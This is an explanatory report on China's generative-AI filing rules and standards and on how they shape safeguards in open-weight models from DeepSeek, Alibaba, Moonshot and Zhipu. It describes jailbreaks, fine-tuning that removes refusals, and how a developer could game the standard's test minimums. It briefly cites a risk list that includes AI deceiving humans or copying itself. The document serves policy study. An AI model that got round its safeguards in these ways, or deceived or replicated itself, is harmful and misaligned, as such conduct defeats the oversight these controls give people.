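# Chinese content-security rules and the safeguards in Chinese open-weight models

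## Open weights, safeguards and the Chinese filing system

China regulates generative AI largely as a source of public speech. Before offering a chatbot or image generator to people in China, a company must assess the service for forbidden and harmful output, then register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. This registration is called a filing (备案). Much of the assessment concerns political content, meaning material that the authorities think undermines national unity or social stability. The wider aim, content security, also covers pornography, discrimination and other unlawful or harmful material.

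DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are prominent developers working under these rules. All four also publish model weights, although the system is built around supervised services. A language model's weights, or parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces for a given input. A model has open weights when its developer posts those numbers for anyone to download, run and alter. The developer has no technical control over copies running on other people's machines.

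Such a model is easy to download. *GLM-5.3*, the page for one of Zhipu's models on the hosting site Hugging Face, gives a few lines of code that download and start it. Getting the hardware to run a model is harder. Moonshot's largest current model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires a rack of specialised chips. But chips can be rented, and the smaller models need far fewer.

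The worry about open weights is that somebody could use a model to cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or work on chemical or biological weapons. Whether Chinese content rules reduce that risk depends a lot on where in the system a developer puts its controls.

### Three places for a control

Suppose a user pastes in a description of an unpatched flaw in a hospital's server software and asks for a program that exploits it to break in. A developer can try to block this request by changing the model's training data, how the model responds, or the service around the model.

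A model learns to write attack code largely from examples of it and from people discussing it. In data filtering, the developer leaves this material out of the training data, so the model never learns the skill and can't help much even if it doesn't refuse. Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out". Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of its latest model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. For its newest flagship, Alibaba removed data aimed at boosting attack skills but kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

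That line is hard to draw because finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it, and a strong programmer, human or machine, can often work out the rest from general knowledge.

The stage at which the developer filters matters too. Developers usually pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, then post-train it on smaller sets of examples and practice tasks. Moonshot's latest model is a post-trained version of an earlier one, according to the launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's product brand. If the cut affected only post-training, the latest model probably retains what the earlier one learned about hacking during pre-training.

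Refusal training makes a model less likely to carry out certain requests, though it may still be able to. The developer collects many requests like the one about the hospital, pairs each with a polite refusal, and trains the model until it is likely to refuse anything similar. In a common variant, the model writes its own replies and the developer rewards the refusals. The 2024 draft of China's standard for generative AI services had a category for this sort of work. According to Bit Wise, developers were to separate "functional" annotations, which make a model more capable, from "security" annotations, which make it more compliant with the content rules.

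A service-layer filter is a separate check that the model's host runs on inputs, outputs or both. It might be a list of blocked keywords, a second, smaller model that classifies text, or a team of human monitors, and Chinese providers use all of these. In the hospital case, the filter could stop the request before the model receives it or delete the program before the user sees it. A commenter on Bit Wise's article described DeepSeek's chatbot starting to answer a politically sensitive question and then removing the whole reply. This is one person's anecdote, but it is consistent with a filter deleting text that the model had already produced.

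Someone who downloads the weights also gets the effects of data filtering and refusal training, because both shaped those weights. The service-layer filter stays on the host's servers, so the downloader doesn't have to defeat it. The hospital request can therefore meet three obstacles in the developer's own app but at most two in a downloaded copy. A business that builds a product on open weights can add its own filter, but an attacker won't.

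The downloader can then try to remove the safeguards that remain. To undo refusal training, they continue the training with examples in which the model complies. This is ordinary fine-tuning, which companies also use to adapt a model to their own documents or house style, and developers use to improve their own models. Undoing data filtering is also possible in principle, but the attacker has to find the missing material and teach the model a skill it lacks. That should be harder than training it to stop refusing, though how much harder is an empirical question.

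In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked for a more open attitude to training data, with less control over input and more restrictions on output. This is reasonable for a firm that runs a chatbot, because filtering data is expensive and usable data is scarce. But when a firm publishes weights, output controls carry over to recipients less well than data controls do. The weights don't include the output filter, and recipients can undo refusal training by retraining the model.

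### Tampering, tamper resistance and jailbreaks

Tampering means changing a model's weights so that its safeguards stop working. Attackers usually do this by training the model further, but they can also edit the weights directly.

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if undoing it by altering the model's weights requires a lot of time, data or computing power. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree. No developer can prevent someone who has the weights from altering them, so the useful claim is that a safeguard withstands an attacker with a certain budget and level of skill. It also matters whether the altered model still works well. If removing the refusals ruins the model's ability to write working code, an attacker who wanted to use that code against a hospital has gained nothing.

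A jailbreak leaves the weights alone. It is a prompt that gets the model to answer something it was trained to refuse. The user might claim to run the hospital's security team and to need the program for an authorised test. Bit Wise gives an invented political example, in which a model declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests and then, asked by a supposed researcher for samples of false foreign reporting about them, recites the events anyway. (Bit Wise adds that commercial Chinese chatbots don't fall for anything that simple.)

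The two attacks call for different defences. Jailbreaks work on both hosted services and downloaded copies, but a host that notices one can update its filter or ban the account. Tampering with a downloaded copy happens in private. The attacker does the work once, and the altered model then answers plainly worded requests from the attacker and anyone the attacker shares it with.

A good score on a jailbreak test is therefore weak evidence that a model resists tampering. A model could refuse every known trick prompt and still lose its refusals after brief retraining. A model that resists retraining but gives in to a trick prompt is a less interesting case, because anyone who can get the program with a prompt has no need to alter the weights.

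### The four developers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in early 2025 for its low-cost reasoning model R1. Its main model is now V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) includes an October update of the model in a roundup of new open models. "Flash" refers to the small model in the range, but DeepSeek is phasing out the larger V4-Pro and sending its traffic to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro arrives (DeepSeek, 2026).

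Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. Its flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights, so customers can use it only through Alibaba's services. The previous release, Qwen3.8-Max in August, had been the first Max model with published weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The team still plans to publish the smaller Qwen4 models.

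Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi chatbot. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services on 23 October 2026 and posted the weights on Hugging Face about two weeks later (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It opened its flagship GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that outside developers would get access after a safety assessment, and that Zhipu planned to release the weights "responsibly". IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported that outside developers got access on 2 December. Until the GLM-5.4 weights are released, the Zhipu flagship that anyone can download is GLM-5.3, from late August. Its licence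 explicitly permits fine-tuning, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

In early December 2026, two of the four companies offer their leading model for download, one has promised to, and Alibaba has decided against it for now. Keeping the weights closed is the only safeguard that completely prevents tampering by downloaders, and it works only until the weights are released.

### Filing, and a word with two meanings

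The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which China issued in July 2023, require providers to file with the Cyberspace Administration if their services have "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover any general chatbot. The Administration's provincial offices handle much of the scrutiny. Under the 2024 draft standard, providers hand over their annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The authorities also get access to the model before launch and run their own tests. The final version of the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is a recommended standard, so it does not bind providers by itself. Its title uses the word 安全 (*ānquán*), which covers both "safety", keeping a system from causing unintended harm, and "security", protecting it against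 attack and abuse. The drafters' own English title says "security requirements". *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly renders the word as "safety", on the grounds that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate abuse.

The double meaning makes it hard to work out what these companies do. When Zhipu announced that GLM-5.4 would open to outside developers after a 安全 assessment, readers could not tell from the word alone whether the company was checking for political content, help with hacking, or both.

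### Three questions, and what could answer them

Three kinds of evidence help to show whether the filing rules drive these developers' safety training. Legal texts and standards establish who counts as a provider and what providers must do, but not whether those obligations motivate the training. Developers' technical papers describe what they trained their models to decline. Censorship audits, in which researchers put political questions to a model and record the replies, help to show whether content control is trained into the weights or applied only in the app. If a downloaded copy with no filter still declines to discuss Tiananmen, the filing rules are the obvious explanation. They are a much less certain explanation if the same copy declines the hospital request, because the developer may have been thinking of foreign customers or its reputation, or following what American companies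 do.

Two kinds of experiment test whether the resulting controls protect anyone once the weights are released. In misuse tests, researchers ask a model for help with weapons or intrusions, ideally with every service-layer filter off, and measure how much help it gives. In experiments on altered weights, they retrain the model as an attacker would, ask again, and record what the retraining cost.

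Whether these companies would build safeguards that survive tampering is the hardest of the three questions, because the answer is partly a forecast. The best evidence is their conduct so far, including the data cuts at Moonshot and Alibaba and the decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Beyond that, we can only analyze what regulators, customers and competitors reward, and whether any of them would notice if a safeguard still worked after an outsider had spent a week trying to remove it.

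## What the legal texts and standards require, and whom they bind

China's filing rules consist of one binding regulation and a set of technical documents that companies follow mainly because regulators use them. Seven central government ministries and agencies issued the regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on 10 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. It is short and fairly abstract. The technical documents contain nearly all the measurable requirements, such as how many questions a developer must put to its model, on which subjects, and how many bad answers the model may give.

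### From the law to the filing

Article 4 of the Measures lists five duties. Providers must uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official set of national virtues, and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. They must prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, and respect other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. They must make their services more transparent and accurate. The technical standards later turned these duties, almost one for one, into five categories of risk.

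Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its model's output as the producer of that content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output has to stop it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. This retraining requirement is direct, if modest, evidence that the rules shape how developers train. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

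Article 17 requires services to file if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The authorities designed this criterion for services where people talk to each other, in an earlier regulation on internet platforms, and it now also applies to chatbots. According to 李 and 徐's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a law firm's guide to deploying DeepSeek, the earlier regulation covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to do particular things.

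Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, but the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists three procedures now in use. Algorithm filing is done online with a self-assessment report and applies to recommendation algorithms generally. Model filing, for generative services, takes more work. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration reviews the company's documents and tests the model, then passes the application to the national office, which reviews it again and issues a number. Registration is a lighter procedure for a product that directly calls a model someone else has already filed, and the product's operator doesn't submit a safety assessment report. Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, a vendor guide updated in August 2026, describes the same split between filing and registration.

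Under the Guangzhou guide, applicants supply two kinds of test account, one with the service's added moderation and one without it. Regulators can therefore see how the model behaves without a service-layer filter, which is roughly how it would behave for someone who downloaded the open weights.

### A recommended standard that companies follow anyway

The Measures don't define the security assessment. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, filled the gap in February 2024 with its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). 贾, one of the document's drafters, writes in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that it is not mandatory and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it. But under TC260-003, providers applying for a filing should carry out its assessment and submit the report, signed by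 the people responsible for the company, for security and for legal compliance.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a later national standard with the same English title. The "/T" marks it as recommended. According to its introduction, it is meant to support filing, registration and testing. Three of the four developers helped draft these documents. Alibaba's cloud company worked on both, Zhipu on the 2024 one and DeepSeek on the 2025 one.

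A company that ignores a recommended standard breaks no law, but it then has to satisfy the regulator some other way. Under TC260-003, a provider could depart from a provision if it explained its alternative and proved that it worked as well, and a report could conclude that the company met the requirements only "partially". However, Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, as reporting that in practice provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard sets. NetEase advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions where the text requires 2,000, and to show a 97% refusal rate where it requires 95%.

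### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the 2025 standard lists 31 risks in five categories. Developers use this list to filter training data, write test questions and judge answers, so the assessment may not cover a risk that isn't on it. The standard also emphasizes some categories more than others.

| Category in Appendix A | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk in the test-question bank | Minimum questions per risk in the refusal bank |
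|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 20 |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 20 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | None |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | None |
| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | None |

The political risks are in A.1, where three of the eight items are explicitly political: inciting subversion of state power, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. The others are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else that laws prohibit. Several of these can also be political in practice. Depending on who is judging, "false and harmful information" could cover an accurate account of a protest as well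 as a fake cancer cure.

A.2 covers discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, with a catch-all for other kinds. A.3 includes copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets, and A.4 includes defamation and invasion of privacy. A.5 covers two risks, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, in services where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

None of the 31 items mentions cyberattacks, malware, or chemical or biological weapons, though an assessor could classify them under existing items. A program for breaking into a hospital's servers might come under A.4's "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" or A.1's catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, and a bomb recipe might count as promoting terrorism. But the developer writes the questions, and can meet every minimum in the standard without including any about weapons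 or hacking.

TC260-003 did mention these dangers in a paragraph of Chapter 4, which instructed providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The paragraph came with no test, threshold or question bank. The assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could do nothing about biological weapons and still report that it met the requirements in full.

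The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped even that paragraph, as Bit Wise noticed, and the final 2025 text doesn't restore it. The standard's cybersecurity clauses protect the service from attackers, but they don't keep the model from helping a user attack someone else. Providers must watch their inputs for injection attacks, audit their software for vulnerabilities, and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave.

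### The assessment, step by step

The assessment in the 2025 standard begins with training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the developer takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy information", meaning mainly content that carries one of the 29 risks in A.1 to A.4, the developer must not use the source. The developer samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters all the data it has kept, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

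The filtered data goes through a final check. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least 10% of the whole collection, and at least 98% of that sample must be free of them. A collection of a billion documents could therefore pass with about 20 million that contain listed risks.

The standard's data filtering isn't aimed at dangerous knowledge. A virology paper that explains how a pathogen became more transmissible would pass, because it is neither subversive nor discriminatory. A companion standard on training data, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, might address such material. The English translation is of a draft, and its translators at CSET had found no public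 copy of the final 2025 text when they published.

Under the 2025 standard, the developer must treat the safety of the model's output as one of its main measures of quality during training. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety annotations (the "security" annotations of the 2024 draft) and using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before testing it again. At least one reviewer must approve each safety annotation. According to Bit Wise, a draft of the companion standard on annotation also required safety annotations to make up at least 30% of the total, though that figure may have changed in the final version. The filing rules therefore reward safety training, describe how to do it, and supply the list of subjects.

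The developer also builds a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each risk in A.1 and 100 for each in A.2. Those minimums total only 2,500, so the developer chooses how to divide the rest. No minimum applies to copyright, privacy or any other risk outside A.1 and A.2. The developer updates the library at least once a week, a schedule better suited to political news than to chemistry.

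The test-question bank needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and every language the service supports. The developer draws at least 1,000 at random, puts them to the model, and has people judge the answers. In another test, software judges the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

This test applies to "model-generated content", which the 2025 standard defines as what comes directly from the model, before any other processing. A filter that deletes bad answers therefore can't help the model pass, and the developer has to reach the required 90% largely through training data and safety training. The definition doesn't obviously rule out a hidden instruction that the host places before each question, since that changes the input. This definition and the unmoderated test accounts in Guangzhou's guide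 are the best evidence in the legal texts that the rules push developers to build political controls into the weights.

A separate, smaller refusal bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should decline, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2. It need not cover the other 14 risks. The developer draws at least 300 questions from the bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them, so it can answer at most 15 in a sample of 300.

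The last bank contains at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse. They cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each subject. The developer again draws at least 300 questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. This bank prevents a developer from meeting the requirements with a model that passes the refusal test by declining to discuss China. The model has to give acceptable answers about subjects such as Chinese history, which is harder to train than refusal. None of the listed subjects involves programming, chemistry or biology, so a model that refused nearly every question about pathogens would do no worse on this test.

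Developers run all these tests themselves. They may hire an outside assessor, but Bit Wise reports that almost none had. It also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can hide non-compliant training data from the regulator. The tests are plain questions and answers, and the standard doesn't require red teaming, in which testers try to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer. A separate Chinese standard on machine-learning security covers resistance to adversarial attacks, and Bit Wise suggests that parts of it may apply to jailbreaks.

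### How much a passing model can get wrong

A model can completely fail some of the 31 risks and still reach the 90% pass mark. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 questions spread evenly over the risks, about 32 for each. A model that fails every question on three risks and answers the rest acceptably would give about 97 bad answers and pass with 90.3%. If it also failed every question on a fourth risk, it would score 87.1% and fail.

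The even spread is an assumption, and the 2025 standard doesn't require it. Its minimums apply to the question bank, from which the developer draws at random. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, a draw of 1,000 uses half of them. A risk in A.1 or A.2 with the minimum of 50 questions then contributes about 25, and any other risk with the minimum of 20 contributes about 10. The minimums total 1,130 questions, so the developer can assign the remaining 870 to risks its model handles well.

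The model can give 100 bad answers and still pass. It could reach that number with 25 on each of four risks from the first two categories, or 10 on each of ten of the other 14 risks. Its score would average exactly 90% in both cases, so whether it passed would depend on which questions were drawn. It would pass practically every time if it failed on only three risks from the first two categories, and about 95% of the time if it failed on only nine of the others.

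The refusal bank makes it harder for a model to pass while failing completely on a risk in A.1 or A.2. If the bank has 500 questions and a risk has the minimum of 20, a draw of 300 would include about 12 on that risk, and the model may answer no more than 15 of the 300. A model that answered every question on one of these 17 risks would probably still pass, but one that did so on two would almost certainly fail. The remaining 14 risks have no similar check.

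A larger question bank doesn't necessarily test each risk more thoroughly, because the minimum number of questions per risk is fixed. NetEase recommends a bank of up to 10,000 questions. In a draw of 1,000 from a bank that size, about five questions would cover a risk that has 50 in the bank, and about two would cover a risk that has 20. A developer that wants an honest test has to add questions on every risk as the bank grows.

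Suppose a developer chooses to test its model on weapons and writes the minimum of 20 questions under A.4's item on endangering health, all of them about making nerve agents. If the model answers every question in full and does well on everything else, it scores about 99%.

These calculations describe the written minimum. A company that designed its question bank to exploit that minimum would still have to get it past the regulator, which receives the bank and runs its own tests. Bit Wise notes that the official tests may or may not resemble the ones in the standard. A provincial office could ask about nerve agents, but no published rule requires it to, and a developer preparing for the filing has far more reason to prepare for questions about separatism.

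### Who has to file

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A provider is any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model. The measures clearly cover DeepSeek's chatbot and Alibaba's sale of Qwen to Chinese app developers.

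Research and internal use are exempt as long as the organisation doesn't offer the service to the mainland public. For example, a bank that runs Qwen on its own servers to summarise reports for its staff has nothing to file under the Measures. The regulator's April 2023 draft did not clearly exempt these uses. In *平衡与发展*, Han Kun lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) credit public comments for the change and argue that it greatly reduces the burden on companies still developing a model.

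On a plain reading of Article 2, the Interim Measures also don't apply to a Chinese company that serves only foreign users. TC260-003 defined generative AI services as services to the public within the People's Republic. The 2025 standard refers only to "the public", without the territorial limit, but a recommended standard can't widen the scope of a regulation. Article 20 lets the authorities take technical measures against foreign services offered in China that break Chinese rules, which in practice can mean blocking them.

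Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions publishing weights, so it is unclear whether they cover it. A regulator could argue that the Measures do, because Article 22 defines providers to include those who offer services through programmable interfaces "and other means". The argument would be that publishing weights is one of those other means, since someone in China who downloads a model can use it to generate text.

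The rest of the regulation fits this reading badly. Weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. Providers must sign agreements with registered users, suspend those who break the law, stop illegal content when they find it, and handle complaints, and a developer can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. The more natural reading is that uploading weights isn't, by itself, a service under the Measures. An abstract for the Chinese article *从代码开源到权重开放* ("From Open-Source Code to Open Weights") lists legal regulation among the things China still has to build for open weights. It presents openness as a strategic choice that helps China offset restrictions on its access to computing power and get its models running on domestic chips.

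All four developers have to file for their own chatbots and APIs, but the filing applies to the service, and neither text requires a developer to publish the version it assessed. A developer could upload an earlier version that had no refusal training and remain within the written rules, though the models these four have published may well be the ones they filed.

### When somebody else changes the model

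If a small company downloads GLM-5.3, fine-tunes it on legal documents and offers the result to the Chinese public as a legal adviser, it becomes a provider. The Measures then apply to it directly, including the duty to use foundation models from lawful sources. It is less clear which procedure the company has to follow.

Under TC260-003, a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model had to choose one that had been filed. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. But according to Bit Wise, some Chinese lawyers thought that a company that fine-tuned an unfiled model enough could file the result as its own. The clause was dropped from the national standard at the draft stage.

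The lighter registration procedure is for products that "directly" call a filed model (直接调用), and the Guangzhou government's guide gives no rule for a model that the company has fine-tuned first. The cautious reading is that fine-tuning makes it a different model, which needs its own filing and assessment. Otherwise, a company could strip the refusals out of a filed model, register the product without a safety assessment report, and rely on tests of a model it no longer uses.

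Institutions still keep track of where their models came from. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering AI projects on campus, has a section for projects that fine-tune an existing model. The applicant gives the base model's name, whether it is domestic or foreign, and whether it was obtained commercially or as free open source. The applicant also gives the model's filing number or ticks "not filed". Another section records whether the users are the researchers themselves, a department, the whole university or the public. The Measures also distinguish between public and internal use.

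The clause in the 2025 standard that comes closest to covering weights outside the provider's control deals with models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The user must activate the service through an official channel. The device must have a security module that checks output against a keyword list and keeps logs, and the provider must send the module new keywords and security patches whenever the device connects to the network. The drafters therefore did consider models that leave the data centre, and their solution was to ship the service-layer filter with the model and keep a connection to it. This works for a phone maker's assistant but not for bare weights, because someone who downloads those doesn't install the module.

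No clause in the Measures, TC260-003 or the 2025 standard requires a test on altered weights. The provider must assess the model again after an important update, but this covers only the provider's own changes. The backdoor check covers faults already in the model, and providers monitor for adversarial attacks only in what users type into the service. A developer could therefore pass every test even if an outsider could remove the model's refusals in an afternoon.

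### What the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 adds

In September 2025, TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which acknowledges the problem. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the framework as giving technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. The framework is non-binding guidance.

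Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework identifies two such risks. A flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", which is a fair description of tampering. The only countermeasure it proposes is to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. The recommendation addresses flaws that spread by accident, but not those a criminal introduces on purpose by retraining a model.

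The framework is more useful on weapons. It warns that AI could loosen control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it recommends that developers exclude sensitive data in these fields from training. For open-weight models, this is better than more refusal training. If the drafters added weapons to the list in Appendix A, developers would have to filter training data for them and write test questions about them, under procedures they already follow. The standard would still need a stricter limit than 2% or 4%, because a few good documents on nerve agents may be enough to teach a model dangerous knowledge.

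Whether that will happen is uncertain. Sheehan and Singer point out that political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. But they think China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after the framework's first version appeared in 2024, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within about a year. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely.

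## Signs of the rules in the models: developers' papers and censorship audits

The standard gives developers good reason to train political controls into their models. If they did, signs of it should appear in their technical papers and in their models' answers to political questions.

The most useful paper is DeepSeek's on R1, the model it released in January 2025. The version that *Nature* published that September has a long safety section, which gives results for the model with and without DeepSeek's service-layer filter.

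### How DeepSeek trained R1 to be safe

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the model's safety training. The team gathered 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, labelled each answer "safe" or "unsafe" under internal guidelines, and trained a second model, the reward model, to tell the two apart. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. This stage included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, and the reward model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answers.

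This was a small part of the work. The team used about 80,000 questions on maths, code, science and logic, and added the safety and helpfulness rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Longer training on such rewards can teach a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. R1 also learned from 800,000 worked examples, which the paper sorts into maths, code, science, logic and "general". The general examples may include some refusals, but the paper gives no count.

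DeepSeek doesn't seem to have aimed specifically for refusals. In one of its evaluations, a safe and informative answer earns five points, a refusal four, and an unsafe answer none. Only refusals count as correct on the standard's refusal bank, so a company training mainly for that test would probably have scored answers differently.

### The filter around R1

DeepSeek's official services add a two-step filter. The first step compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, the second step sends the exchange and eleven written rules to V3, DeepSeek's earlier general-purpose model. V3 checks whether the reply breaks any of the rules, and the system can then withdraw the reply. This filter probably removed the political answer that the commenter on Bit Wise's article saw vanish.

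Most of the rules cover things that any AI company would forbid, such as help with weapons, drugs, hacking or self-harm. Rule 2 requires replies to follow "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". This is the closest the safety section comes to mentioning the filing rules, and it names no country or statute. Rule 8 forbids teaching people "how to bypass network restrictions", which in China would include getting around the national firewall. Rule 5 forbids language that creates "extreme social division". The keyword list would show much more clearly how political the filter is, but DeepSeek hasn't published it.

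DeepSeek's own test set also overlaps with the standard. It has 28 subcategories under four headings: discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. One group covers breaches of business ethics, intellectual property infringement, leaked trade secrets and unfair competition. These are odd topics for a chatbot safety test, but they closely resemble the standard's category of commercial violations. The test set also covers terrorism, pornography and violence, which the standard places in its first category, alongside subversion and separatism. The test set has no heading for subversion, separatism or the national image. Either DeepSeek tests those separately or it left them out of a paper for an international journal.

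### R1 with and without the filter

For each of the 28 subcategories, Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers. They then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and translated the original set into a total of 50 languages. They also ran public benchmarks, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

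| Test | R1 alone | R1 with DeepSeek's filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's questions: unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek's questions: refusals | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Same questions with jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Same questions with jailbreaks: refusals | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| HarmBench: safety score | 35.0% | 89.3% |
| 50 languages: safety score | 74.2% | 85.9% |

The middle column shows the results for R1 as downloaded. With jailbreaks, the downloaded model gives unsafe answers about 86% of the time, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek's service.

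The filtered results also flatter the model in the paper's text. Guo and colleagues write that R1 does exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, it gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions. Without it, the figure was 28.9%, the worst of the six models they compared. (The comparison is a little unfair to R1, because the figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies run.)

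The researchers attribute the low HarmBench score largely to copyright, since R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request. Copyright is one of the subjects that the standard does not require the refusal bank to cover. When the judge scored only R1's final answer, the unfiltered score rose from 35% to 58%, so some of the offending material was in the reasoning, which anyone who downloads the model can also read.

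The refusal rates are hard to reconcile with the filing test. Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample from the refusal bank, but R1 on its own refused only 5.6% of DeepSeek's questions. The two sets of questions differ, and many of DeepSeek's probably deserve a careful answer. But *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a test much closer to the official one. Twelve models were given risky questions from 17 categories, the same number as the refusal bank covers. R1 refused only about 32% of the questions on discrimination, far below the best model, an older one from Alibaba. R1 gave no harmful answers in the refusal test as a whole, so it was mostly answering risky questions harmlessly.

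Discrimination is one of the two categories the refusal bank has to cover. If the filing test had shaped all of R1's refusals, the model should have done much better on discrimination. DeepSeek may have filed a different version, or the regulator may have cared mainly about the political questions.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025), an outside study of R1's reasoning, concluded that the model had not gone through extensive safety training and found some evidence that it was substantially less safe than V3.

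Guo and colleagues acknowledge that open weights allow tampering, writing that further fine-tuning of a public model "could compromise inherent safety protections". They advise developers who build services on R1 to add a filter like DeepSeek's, but an attacker has no reason to add one.

### What later reports disclose

DeepSeek's next major report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains less about safety. Its table of contents has entries for architecture, training, benchmarks, Chinese writing, search and office work, but none for safety.

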